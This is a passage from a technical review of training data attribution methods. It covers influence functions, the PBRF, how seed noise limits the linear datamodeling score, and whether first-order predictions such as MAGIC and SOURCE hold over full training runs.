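This limitation affects one of Grosse and colleagues' most surprising findings. For a query asking for a translation from English to Mandarin, a training passage with English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations had an influence of 0.116. When they put the Mandarin first in each pair, the influence fell to 0.030, hardly more than the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone. This could mean that language models learn little about translating in one direction from examples of the other. But as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge, models might instead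 learn to generalize across word order through nonlinear changes that influence functions leave out. Agreement with the PBRF can't show which explanation is right, because the PBRF also describes only what happens near the finished model.

### The PBRF in later work

Other researchers soon adopted the PBRF as a reference. *Efficient Parametric Approximations of Neural Network Function Space Distance* (Dhawan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) treated the result of directly minimizing the PBRF objective as ground truth. It estimated that result by replacing the objective's first term with an approximation that doesn't require storing the training data. These estimates correlated more strongly with the PBRF than estimates from conjugate gradients, which in effect minimize a linearized version of the objective. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (Heo, Yun and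 colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to changes in a graph's connections.

In 2026, Choi and colleagues also used the PBRF to test predictions about removing whole groups of training examples. The standard prediction for a group is the sum of its members' scores, in which large positive and negative effects can cancel. Their method splits each group into two clusters and weights each cluster's contribution separately, with weights chosen to account for the curvature of the removed examples' losses.

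For each of three models, Choi and colleagues drew 100 random groups of training examples and measured how removing each group affected 100 queries. Besides rank correlation, they reported R² to check the sizes of the predicted effects. Multiplying each group's summed prediction by a single factor, chosen in the same way, raised R² for all three models, and using separate weights for the two clusters raised it further. For logistic regression on images of dogs and fish, with 30% of the training data removed, the median R² was 0.891 with the single factor and 0.945 with separate weights. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with 1% removed, the values were 0.965 and 0.975. They used the PBRF as their reference even for logistic regression, which takes little time to retrain.

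Some recent work uses the PBRF to justify influence scores rather than to test them. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to weight the data for steering a model's internal activations, cites the PBRF to explain why scores based on the damped Gauss–Newton matrix make sense for a network that hasn't reached a minimum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the PBRF a subsection in its survey of attribution methods. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) accepts that influence functions often approximate the PBRF well, but adds that there is no universal consensus on how to interpret influence functions in neural networks.

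### The objection that the target was made to fit

Wei and colleagues object that Bae and colleagues use a non-standard objective "chosen specifically to be closer to influence functions". Good agreement with this objective is then partly a result of how Bae and colleagues defined it. The agreement shows that the scores were computed accurately, but not that they predict anything a developer would see after changing the data and training in the usual way.

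The waiting-time model shows how a score can pass this test and still be wrong about ordinary training. At a prediction of 4 minutes, the influence function gives the 4-minute example a score of zero, and the PBRF also shows no effect. Yet if ordinary training continues to its minimum, the prediction ends half a minute higher without that example than with it. In this model, the PBRF differs from the ordinary effect by the same half minute for all three examples, so the discrepancy would not affect a correlation. In a network, where the curvature of the loss varies from example to example, the discrepancy can change the ranking.

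Damping makes the problem worse, because the same λ appears in the scores and in the target. When Bae and colleagues increased λ, the linearization and solver errors shrank, but the damping gap grew. Raising λ could therefore improve agreement with the PBRF while moving the PBRF further from the result of ordinary training. With a very large λ, the parameters hardly move, and both the PBRF and the influence function come close to the gradient dot product divided by λ, so they would agree almost perfectly even if curvature mattered a great deal in ordinary training.

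The choice of target can also change which method performs best. Grosse and colleagues found that influence functions predicted the PBRF better than the gradient dot product did on the concrete and energy data, and concluded that accurate estimates require the Gauss–Newton matrix. Wei and colleagues used the same two datasets with ordinary continued training, and no influence function reached the peak agreement of the best gradient product. The two groups used different networks and training settings, so the target may not be the only reason their results differ. But the PBRF penalizes changed predictions, and the gradient dot product ignores that penalty, so testing against the PBRF puts the dot product at a disadvantage.

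Even so, the test doesn't guarantee close agreement, and ResNet-20 reached only 0.81. A poor solver, a crude approximation of the curvature or a strongly nonlinear response would each lower the agreement. These are the errors that matter to someone developing a faster way to compute influence functions. Retraining would mix them with the much larger gaps, so the developer couldn't tell whether a change to the algorithm had helped.

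### Uses that may not need retraining

Bae and colleagues accept that the PBRF may not match retraining, but reply that many uses of influence functions don't depend on exact retraining effects. Someone looking for mislabelled data, for example, needs a list with the bad labels near the top, but the scores don't have to predict how a retrained model would behave.

To support this, they took a tenth of MNIST, gave 10% of the images random labels, and trained an MLP on the result. They then estimated how much removing each image would change the loss on that same image. Removing a mislabelled image tends to change its loss a lot, because the model has little other reason to predict the wrong label. The top 20% of images ranked by PBRF effect contained over 80% of the mislabelled ones. Ranking by influence functions also did better than chance.

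This shows that the PBRF contains useful information about label errors, but random inspection is an easy baseline to beat. Bae and colleagues didn't compare their rankings with one based on retraining, so the experiment doesn't show how much a user would lose by giving up retraining. They also didn't compare their rankings with a simple list of the highest-loss images.

The reply also applies to only some uses of the scores. In the example with P and Q, the PBRF shows no effect for Q, just as continued training does. That does no harm when looking for bad labels, but it would mislead a developer deciding whether to leave a website out of the next model's training text.

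## How much of a retraining result is random noise

When a method's scores don't match the results of retraining, the method may be bad, or the retraining results may be mostly noise. Schioppa and colleagues took the weak early results as a sign that scores can't predict the outcome of a long training run, while other researchers attribute them to random variation between runs. Averaging retraining results over more seeds can help distinguish these explanations. Agreement should rise towards 1 if training noise causes the mismatch, but level off well below 1 if the method is the problem.

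### One image against a change of seed

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, compared leave-one-out effects with training noise. They kept the retraining feasible by using two tiny datasets, one of 150 images of three handwritten digits and one of 500 images from CIFAR-10. They trained a small convolutional network from ten random initializations, with and without each training image, and kept the last five checkpoints of every run. They then tested whether the average effect of each training image on each test image differed from zero.

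The p-value of such a test is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if there is no real effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The average p-value over all pairs was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10. For a network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images, it was 0.761 over a sample of 1,000 pairs.

These averages are hard to interpret on their own. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give p-values that average about 0.5, so 0.692 and 0.761 suggest that this test overstates the noise. Comparing settings is more informative. When Nguyen and colleagues fixed the initialization and varied only the batches, the average fell to 0.025 for the digits but only to 0.487 for CIFAR-10. For a vision transformer on the same digits, the average was 0.786 even though every run began from the same pretrained model.

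Some pairs had a clear effect in every experiment with the small convolutional network, but almost none did with the transformer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing and using attribution scores only on such low-noise pairs. However, finding these pairs requires the repeated retraining that people use attribution scores to avoid.

Noise doesn't fully explain the poor match between the methods' scores and the leave-one-out effects. Even after averaging, none of the methods' scores correlated with those effects, and the correlation was still weak among the low-noise pairs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the scores describe a small local change to the model, while retraining changes it globally, much as Bae and colleagues had argued.

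But ten initializations may also be too few. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". They trained a small multilayer perceptron on the concrete data and predicted leave-one-out effects with unrolled differentiation, which follows a small change in an example's weight through every training step. The predictions' correlation with the retrained outputs was close to zero for single runs and approached 0.9 when they averaged over hundreds of seeds.

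This result shows that a leave-one-out test with few seeds can make an accurate method look useless. It doesn't show that the methods Nguyen and colleagues tested are also accurate, because it covers only one query and one small network, and unrolled differentiation takes far more computation than those methods.

### How noise limits the linear datamodeling score

Removing half of the data has a much larger effect than removing one example, but the linear datamodeling score (LDS) is still noisy. Vary and colleagues identify three sources of error: the retrained outputs depend on the seed, the attribution scores depend on the model used to compute them, and researchers can test only a limited number of subsets.

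To see what the seed does, consider the expected output for each subset, meaning the average over all possible seeds. The variance of this expected output across subsets is the signal. The variance between seeds on the same subset is the noise, and λ is the ratio of noise to signal. (This λ has nothing to do with damping.) Averaging over R seeds divides the noise variance by R. The remaining noise doesn't change the covariance between predictions and outputs, but it does increase the variance of the outputs, which appears under a square root in the denominator of the correlation. Hence

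measured correlation = noise-free correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. Adding more subsets doesn't remove it, because the result then settles at the attenuated value.

Vary and colleagues estimated λ from their large sets of retrained models. The last three columns below show the formula's results for a perfect predictor of the expected outputs, which has a noise-free correlation of 1.

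| Data and model | Subsets × seeds | Median λ | Ceiling, 1 seed | Ceiling, 5 seeds | Ceiling, 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 300 × 40 = 12,000 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI, BERT | 400 × 20 = 8,000 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 400 × 20 = 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the seed causes over three times as much variance as changing which half of the images the network sees. Even a perfect predictor would therefore reach a Pearson correlation of only about 0.48 in a test with one seed. This ceiling is for a typical query, and noisier queries have lower ones. The ceiling is almost the same for the LDS, which uses Spearman correlation.

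The formula also shows why leave-one-out tests are much harder. In the earlier example with 50,000 training examples that each shift the output by one unit, random halves produce a standard deviation of 112 units in the output. With λ at 3.43, the standard deviation between seeds is about 207 units. A leave-one-out test has to detect effects of one unit against that noise, so its ceiling with one seed is about 0.005. Raising the ceiling to 0.9 would take over 180,000 seeds for each removed example. Real effects vary more in size, and the largest can be detected with far fewer seeds. Still, the calculation helps explain why the methods that Deng and colleagues tested on neural networks did much worse in leave-one-out tests than on the LDS.

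### Comparing published scores

Park and colleagues reported an LDS of 0.271 for TRAK on CIFAR-10 and 0.416 on QNLI, using five seeds. Vary and colleagues followed the same training setups, so their noise ratios should roughly apply to these scores. Without training noise, the two scores would be about 0.35 and 0.42. About half of the difference between the datasets therefore comes from noise in the retrained outputs rather than from how well TRAK works on images or text.

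Noise is a poor excuse for the rest of the shortfall on CIFAR-10, since even the corrected score of 0.35 is far below 1.

Comparing methods on the same retrained models is safer than comparing results from different papers, because noise lowers all scores on the same models by about the same factor. Suppose one paper reports a correlation of 0.30 on CIFAR-10 with one seed, and another reports 0.40 with five seeds. At the median noise ratio, the correlations without noise would be 0.63 and 0.52, so the method with the lower published score is better. Readers need to know how many seeds each paper used, and preferably the noise ratio as well.

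### Estimating the noise instead of averaging it away

With a fixed number of training runs, using more seeds per subset leaves fewer subsets. Vary and colleagues avoid most of this trade-off by estimating the noise and correcting for it:

1. Train at least two models with different seeds on every subset and average their outputs.
2. Compute the variance between seeds on each subset, and average it over the subsets to estimate the noise variance.
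3. Divide the noise variance by the number of seeds and subtract the result from the variance of the averaged outputs. What remains estimates the signal variance.
4. Compute the correlation with the signal variance in the denominator.

For example, suppose each subset has two seeds, the noise variance is 3.4, and the averaged outputs have a variance of 2.7. Averaging halves the noise variance to 1.7, so the signal variance is 1.0. A measured correlation of 0.30 is then corrected to 0.30 × √(2.7/1.0), or 0.49.

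On CIFAR-10, this correction with two seeds removed much of the bias that remained after ordinary averaging over 20 seeds. According to the error bounds that Vary and colleagues prove, ten times as many runs reduce the error by a factor of about 3.2 with the correction and about 2.2 with ordinary averaging.

A researcher may still need a five-seed score to compare with older papers. They can use the formula to estimate the noise-free correlation and λ from two seeds, then calculate the score five seeds would have given. This was as accurate as running all five seeds, and it accounts for the two- to fivefold reduction in training runs mentioned earlier.

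The correction is less reliable when the noise is much larger than the signal, because it then divides by a small and uncertain number. Vary and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the estimated signal variance of a quarter of the observed variance. With two seeds, this minimum leaves some attenuation uncorrected for queries with a noise ratio above six.

Attribution scores are also noisy, because a method can give different scores when applied to different trained models. Averaging the scores from several models reduces this noise according to a similar formula. Vary and colleagues could usually use two sets of scores to predict the LDS of much larger averages to within 0.008, though TRAK scores from single models on CIFAR-10 were noisier and required five sets. Unlike noise in the retrained outputs, this noise is a weakness of the method for anyone who has only one model. Correcting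 for it shows how well the method could do with more models rather than how well it does with one.

### Too few subsets

The last source of error is that a Spearman correlation from a small sample is, on average, slightly closer to zero than the true value. If the true value is 0.27 and the data follow a normal distribution, the average result is about 0.22 with four subsets and 0.26 with 32. Averaging over 2,000 queries removes much of the random error but none of this bias.

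A formula from the 1940s corrects it using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With M subsets,

corrected Spearman = [(M + 1) × Spearman − 3 × Kendall] / (M − 2)

In the test on CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with this correction came as close to the result from all 300 as 96 subsets without it. With four subsets, the typical error in the average over 2,000 queries was only 3.2%, but four subsets would give almost no information about a single query.

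### The average model and this particular model

Variation between seeds is noise only if the goal is to measure the average effect across seeds. Suppose removing an example raises the loss on a query by 1.0 with seed A and lowers it by 0.8 with seed B, so the average effect is +0.1. A developer deciding whether to use the example in future training runs needs this average, because nobody knows in advance what the effect will be with a new seed. Someone investigating the model trained with seed B needs the −0.8, which has the opposite sign from the average.

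In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Jia and colleagues argue that people usually care about a particular trained and deployed model. They make this point against the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, which scores an example by the average improvement from adding it to other sets of examples. Computing it requires retraining on many subsets, so like a datamodel, it describes the training procedure rather than a particular model.

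In-Run Data Shapley computes scores during the original run instead of retraining. At each step, it estimates how much each example in the batch lowers the loss on a validation example, then adds up these amounts over the run. Its simplest form amounts to computing TracIn at every step instead of at a few checkpoints. It uses the batches and parameters of the actual run, so there are no seeds to average over.

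The scores are specific to one model, but they don't predict how the same run would have ended without the example. This is because they divide up the fall in loss that occurred during training and, like TracIn, leave out how an early step changes later ones.

The most practical evidence for In-Run Data Shapley also concerns a new model. Wang, Jia and colleagues trained GPT-2 on a large text collection, removed the text with negative scores (about 16% of it), and trained again. The new run reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. This result is useful to a developer, and it suggests that scores from one run can carry over to another when the removed group is large. But it doesn't test whether the scores explain the first model. Wang, Jia and colleagues accept that retraining is still useful for studying the learning process in general.

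Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat variation between seeds as part of what attribution should explain. In their view, training draws a model at random from a distribution, and removing an example changes that distribution. The LDS measures only how well scores predict the change in the distribution's mean. In a small regression problem, removing one point moved the average prediction the most, while removing another moved it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from seed to seed. A ranking by average effect would miss how much the second point matters for consistent results.

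The groups of examples that most affected the mean output were also mostly different from those that most affected its variance. Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of the concrete and MNIST data by each effect. The top tenths of the two rankings shared 8% of their subsets for concrete and 11% for MNIST, about as expected by chance. They propose versions of the LDS that also compare the spread or the whole distribution of outputs. On these tests, only unrolled differentiation captured changes in variance well.

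### What fixing the seed does

Averaging over seeds answers the question about the average model. To ask about one model, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, fix everything random in training, including the initialization and the order of the data, and change only the weights of the examples. They split the average squared error of a prediction into two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − expected output)² + variance between seeds

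No attribution method can reduce the variance between seeds, because the data don't determine it. With a fixed seed, this variance is zero by definition, so a perfect prediction is possible in principle. Averaging perfect predictions for many single models would also perfectly predict the average model, but we can't tell from an average effect of +0.1 that the effect was +1.0 with one seed and −0.8 with another.

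A fixed seed makes a run repeatable, but it doesn't keep two runs close together once something in the data has changed. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 twice with identical seeds and settings, changing only one initial weight between runs by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three passes through the data, one network had an accuracy of 41% and the other 31%. The two networks still differed at the end of training, although both had reached nearly 90% accuracy.

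Summers and Dinneen then repeated this with 100 runs. Pairs of final networks that differed only in such a change disagreed on 10.6% of test images, compared with 10.7% when everything random varied, including the whole initialization. A language model gave a similar result. Runs of linear models stayed almost identical throughout, but adding a single hidden layer caused the instability.

Removing a training example changes the parameters by far more than this at the first batch that would have contained it. The runs with and without the example can then drift as far apart as two runs with different seeds. The difference between their outputs is repeatable, but much of it may have little to do with what the model learns from the example. Removing an irrelevant image could produce a difference just as large. This is consistent with Karthikeyan and Søgaard's finding that leave-one-out effects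 were almost unrelated across different initializations.

Sharing seeds between subsets has a similar limit. For GPT-2, Vary and colleagues used the same 20 seeds for every subset. If a seed raises the output equally on all subsets, that shift cancels out of the correlation, but variation remains when a seed raises the output on some subsets and lowers it on others. The ratio of 0.39 measures this remaining variation.

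Ilyas and Engstrom recognize the problem, so they also require training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the effect. They note that many standard training routines aren't smooth and that finding a smooth version can take work. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but the scores then can't account for the data used in those steps.

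Starting later helps because networks are most sensitive early in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network partway through training, slightly changed one, and trained both with the same batches and other random choices. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the copies end in separate low-loss regions, but the same change later was not. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same early sensitivity. Summers and Dinneen saw sensitivity decline more slowly. Their networks varied almost as much when the seeds began to differ a tenth of the way through training as when they differed from the start, though the randomness then continued to the end of the run.

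Kwok and colleagues also found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. This may be why the noise ratios for fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 are so much lower than for the ResNet-9 trained from scratch. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and for some language models, more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable. A low noise ratio for one fine-tuned model therefore does not mean that another will also have a low ratio.

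## Whether predictions must fail over a full training run

With the seed fixed, removing an example has one definite effect on the final model. Schioppa and colleagues argue that attribution scores can't predict this effect over a full training run, and that nobody should judge them on it. Their argument can be read narrowly, as saying that a score computed at one checkpoint becomes less accurate as training continues because its gradients and curvature go out of date. It can also be read broadly, as saying that no first-order prediction can stay accurate over a full run because the effect stops being proportional to the change in an example's weight.

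If only the narrow reading is right, a method that follows the model through training could predict the result of retraining, and retraining would be a fair test of it. Later experiments support the narrow reading. With all randomness fixed, such methods have accurately predicted the results of full training runs for small image networks and of fine-tuning for language models with up to two billion parameters. But they haven't yet done so for a language model trained from scratch over tens of thousands of steps.

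### What the divergence bound leaves open

The broad reading relies on an upper bound that Schioppa and colleagues proved on the distance between a perturbed and an unperturbed run, C|ε|S(1 + exp(2AS)), where S is the sum of the learning rates. They conclude that the distance is no longer proportional to ε once S is large. But S doesn't depend on ε, so for a run of any fixed length the bound is still proportional to |ε|, even if the constant multiplying it is enormous.

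Suppose the curvature in some direction is always −0.1 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step then multiplies the gap between two runs by 1.01, so 1,000 steps multiply it by about 21,000. The final gap is still proportional to the initial gap, so a first-order prediction that includes this growth is exact.

In a real network, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so proportionality holds only while the two runs stay close. With the same growth, an initial gap of 0.000001 ends at 0.02, but an initial gap of 0.001 ends at 21. A first-order prediction could be accurate for the small gap and useless for the large one. Whether it stays accurate through a full run therefore depends on how fast gaps grow in practice and how much data one removes.

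The agreement curves don't settle this, because they compare the effects at every step with scores from the starting checkpoint or, for one version of TracIn, from three checkpoints. They don't test the formula that Schioppa and colleagues derived for following an effect through every step. The decline that the researchers saw would be expected under either reading. Their best evidence for the broad reading is that the distance between runs grew at different rates for different values of ε. This shows proportionality breaking down, but the perturbations gave extra weight to 16 examples at every step.

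Other researchers have since derived more favourable bounds. *Tracing Privacy Leakage of Language Models to Training Data* (2024) gives a less conservative bound and argues that influence functions' accuracy depends on gradient size. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) prove that the error of a path-following prediction needn't grow with the number of steps if longer runs use smaller learning rates. One schedule that meets their conditions sets the learning rate to c/√(Tt) at step t of T. These rates add up to about 2c for a run of any length, so Schioppa and colleagues' limit stops growing too. The result is less reassuring for longer runs that don't lower the learning rate.

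### Carrying an effect through later steps

Wang and colleagues' method, data value embedding, estimates what would happen if one training step left out an example and everything else about the run stayed the same. If the example appears at step s and training ends with step t, the predicted change in the query's output is

effect ≈ ∇f · (I − ηₜHₜ) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) ηₛ∇L(z)

Here η is the learning rate and H is the curvature matrix of the batch at each step. The formula works from right to left. Leaving out the example shifts the parameters by ηₛ∇L(z), and each later step multiplies the shift by I − ηH. At a learning rate of 0.1, a shift in a direction with curvature 1 shrinks by a tenth at every step. After 100 steps almost none of it is left, while about 90% of a shift in a direction with curvature 0.01 remains.

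Hara and colleagues used this formula in 2019, but computing it was too slow for large models. Everything to the right of ∇f does not depend on the query, so Wang and colleagues compute it once for each example and store it as a compressed vector, called the embedding. Each score for a new query then takes one dot product. They compute the embeddings backwards from the last step and approximate the curvature using the gradients of the examples in each batch.

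Under this approximation, later examples with similar gradients cancel part of an earlier example's effect. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text about quantum computing, which affects the final model less if many later texts cover the same subject than if few do. An influence function gives identical texts the same score no matter when they appear in training.

Wang and colleagues checked the scores by retraining a small multilayer perceptron on MNIST for three epochs with the batch order fixed. The scores had a high Spearman correlation with the measured effects, whether an example was left out of only the last epoch or all three. Influence functions correlated very weakly with the same effects. Leaving an example out of every epoch is the harder test, because the prediction has to account for how the change in the first epoch affects the rest of training.

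Wang and colleagues also applied the method to Pythia-410M, a 410-million-parameter language model, but didn't check individual scores by retraining at that size. The average influence of a batch on the final model was very high at the start of training, low for a long stretch, and higher again towards the end. Selecting training data carefully only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout. This result agrees with the pattern in the scores, but it is only weak evidence about individual examples.

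### The wrong optimizer and the learning rate

Data value embedding assumes plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight decay. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this mismatch. They derived a version of the method that also tracks AdamW's running averages of the gradients and their squares, and compared both versions' predictions with the effects of leaving one example out of a training step. The table gives Spearman correlations for the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison.

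| Model and data | Learning rate | Gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| MLP, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
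| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

For GPT-2, the correlation nearly doubled when the formula matched the optimizer used in training, so some of the apparent loss of predictive power came from assuming the wrong optimizer. Lower learning rates also helped in every case. For the two MNIST networks, predictions were more accurate for steps closer to the end of training and almost perfect for the last few.

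Going by the batch sizes and amounts of data, all these runs lasted fewer than 100 steps. A prediction can therefore fail within 100 steps if the learning rate is high enough, so the number of steps alone doesn't determine whether a prediction holds.

Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order expansion. But they define the expansion's error as the whole gap between the true and predicted parameter changes, which includes errors from approximating the curvature. For the convolutional network and the language models, they also computed scores from a random subset of the parameters, which adds error. The low correlations therefore don't show that an exact first-order prediction would fail.

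### Dividing training into segments

Following every training step requires storing information from each one. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs only a few checkpoints because it divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. A segment can be a stretch of ordinary training or a separate stage, such as fine-tuning after pretraining.

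For each segment of K steps with learning rate η, SOURCE calculates two quantities in every direction of curvature h:

new shift per unit of gradient = (1 − exp(−ηKh)) / h

share of an earlier shift that remains = exp(−ηKh)

The first is close to the first section's formula for the shift after k steps, applied to one segment. The second is the share of a shift from earlier segments that remains at the end of the segment. SOURCE multiplies each segment's new shift by the remaining shares for all later segments, adds the results, and divides by the number of training examples.

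Suppose a direction has curvature 0.01 during the first 100 steps and 1 during the next 100, with a learning rate of 0.1. The first segment produces a shift of 9.5 per unit of gradient, but only 0.005% of that shift remains after the second. If the curvature had stayed at 0.01, 90% would remain. An influence function computed at the end uses only the final curvature, so it gives the same result for a direction that always had high curvature and one whose curvature rose later. With a single segment, SOURCE is roughly an influence function with damping chosen to match the number of steps.

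Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, so SOURCE requires about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same EK-FAC approximation. They tested it on models ranging from 560,000 parameters to GPT-2's 120 million. For the LDS, they drew 100 subsets of the training data and retrained between 5 and 100 times on each. They also removed the training examples that scored highest for correctly classified test inputs, retrained, and checked whether the new models got those inputs wrong.

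Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE beat existing methods on both tests, especially for models that hadn't converged or had gone through several stages of training. This supports the narrow reading, since using several checkpoints recovered accuracy that methods based on the final model had lost. But beating other methods doesn't by itself show that first-order predictions are accurate over a full run. SOURCE also estimates an average over batch orders, and Bae and colleagues averaged the retrained outputs over seeds, so their tests measure how well it predicts the average output across runs, not the output of a particular run.

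### Differentiating through the whole run

MAGIC, the method of Ilyas and Engstrom, is a more direct test of the broad reading because it computes the first-order effect without approximating the curvature. It treats the whole training run as one function, whose inputs are the weights of the training examples and whose output is the query's loss. It then finds the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight by working backwards through training:

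1. Start with the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final parameters.
2. Go back one step and reload the batch, the parameters and the optimizer's running averages from that step.
3. Calculate how the weight of each example in the batch affected the query's loss through that step.
4. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the parameters and running averages before the step.
5. Repeat back to the start of training, adding up the contributions of each example.

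MAGIC handles Adam correctly because step 2 includes the optimizer's running averages. Storing every intermediate state would take too much memory, so MAGIC keeps a few and recomputes the rest.

MAGIC also needs the smooth training described in the previous section. Ilyas and Engstrom add a small constant inside a square root in Adam's update, which keeps the derivative from becoming extremely large when a parameter's recent gradients are close to zero.

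They then removed random parts of the training data, retrained with the same initialization and batch order, and computed the LDS. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images removed, MAGIC scored 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best existing method. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the existing methods did no better than chance. The Gemma test covered only fine-tuning with LoRA, so it doesn't show whether MAGIC can predict the effect of removing data from the model's original training. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change in loss.

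The ResNet-9 trained for 12 epochs with batches of 1,000, or 600 steps, and the removed 1% of the data was 500 images. The first-order prediction still worked, which suggests that such predictions don't have to fail over a full training run. The comparison with other methods is less informative, because TRAK and EK-FAC weren't designed to predict the peculiarities of a single run.

MAGIC's predictions became less accurate as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20%. This is expected of a first-order prediction, because a larger change takes the model further from the point where the derivative was taken. The effect eventually stops being proportional to the size of the change, but in these experiments proportionality held well beyond the removal of a single example.

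### Spreading the cost over many queries

Each new query requires another backward pass through training, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Explaining 500 predictions would take as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs, several times as many runs as Park and colleagues needed for an LDS evaluation.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by combining queries. The backward pass is linear in the gradient it starts from, so starting from a weighted sum of query gradients gives the same weighted sum of the queries' scores. If several queries depend on the training data in similar ways, a few well-chosen combinations contain most of the information about all of them. After each backward pass, one extra forward pass measures how much of the result belongs to each query.

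Chen and colleagues propose two ways to choose the combinations. MAGE chooses them to minimize the total squared error in the scores. Some queries have scores many millions of times larger than others, so this total depends almost entirely on those queries. SPELL weights all queries about equally, which suits the LDS better. For 500 queries on CIFAR-10 with 100 backward passes, MAGE had a lower relative error than SPELL (0.16 compared with 0.78), but SPELL had a better LDS (0.45 compared with 0.34).

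The table shows the LDS for 500 queries with 1% of the training data removed. The simple alternative runs MAGIC on only 50 or 100 of the queries and estimates the others from those results. The last column gives the results of running MAGIC on every query.

| Model and method | 50 passes | 100 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, SPELL | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, simple alternative | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
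| GPT-2-style model on TinyStories, SPELL | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.995 |
| GPT-2-style model on TinyStories, simple alternative | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.995 |

Using a fifth of the backward passes therefore gives about half the accuracy. That may be enough for an overview of many queries, but MAGIC itself is better for a few important ones.

The last column adds to the evidence against the broad reading. This ResNet-9 had 10 million parameters and trained for 2,000 steps, over three times as many as in the original MAGIC experiment. Chen and colleagues averaged the results over ten seeds, using each seed for both training and retraining. With 5% of the images removed, MAGIC's LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.78. The 92-million-parameter language model's score stayed above 0.99 even with 5% removed, but it was fine-tuned for only 256 steps at a low learning rate. Ilyas took part in both studies, so the second isn't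 fully independent confirmation.

### Predicting the loss curve

*Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) predicts training step by step in another way, using a simulator learned from past training runs. Given the order of the examples in a new run, the simulator predicts the query's loss after each step, and this predicted curve can be compared with the actual one. Schioppa and colleagues note that Guu and colleagues also object to TracIn's assumption that the effects of separate steps add up, but they consider that the simulator approach takes a lot of compute because each query needs its own simulator.

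A simulator can predict the loss curve of a long training run without being able to predict the effect of removing each example. Suppose a query's loss falls from 2.0 to 0.5 during training and removing one example would change the final value by 0.001. A simulator with an error of 0.01 would reproduce the curve almost perfectly, but it couldn't reliably tell whether the example helped or harmed. An agreement curve directly tests predictions of these effects.

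### A long run from scratch

The best evidence for the broad reading comes from a much longer run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 86 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic, and tried to apply MAGIC to all 30,518 steps. As they worked backwards, the gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, even 0.4% per step multiplies the gradient by about 10⁵³, and standard 32-bit arithmetic can only represent numbers up to about 3 × 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores came out as infinite or undefined.

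A computer that could represent larger numbers wouldn't solve the problem, because a derivative that large would predict an absurd change in loss from removing any real piece of text. It could describe only changes far too small to matter. For this model and way of training, first-order prediction over the full run did fail.

Lee and colleagues also repeated the calculation with a limit on the size of the gradient. This made all the scores finite, but the LDS was only 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another, neither clearly different from chance. These results are weaker evidence because scores calculated with the limit are not the exact derivative, and each LDS was computed from only 12 subsets.

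MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues trained a 152-million-parameter model for 100 more steps from each of four checkpoints. They then retrained from each checkpoint 48 times, leaving out 1% of the new data each time. The median LDS was at least 0.99 for three checkpoints and 0.86 for the other.

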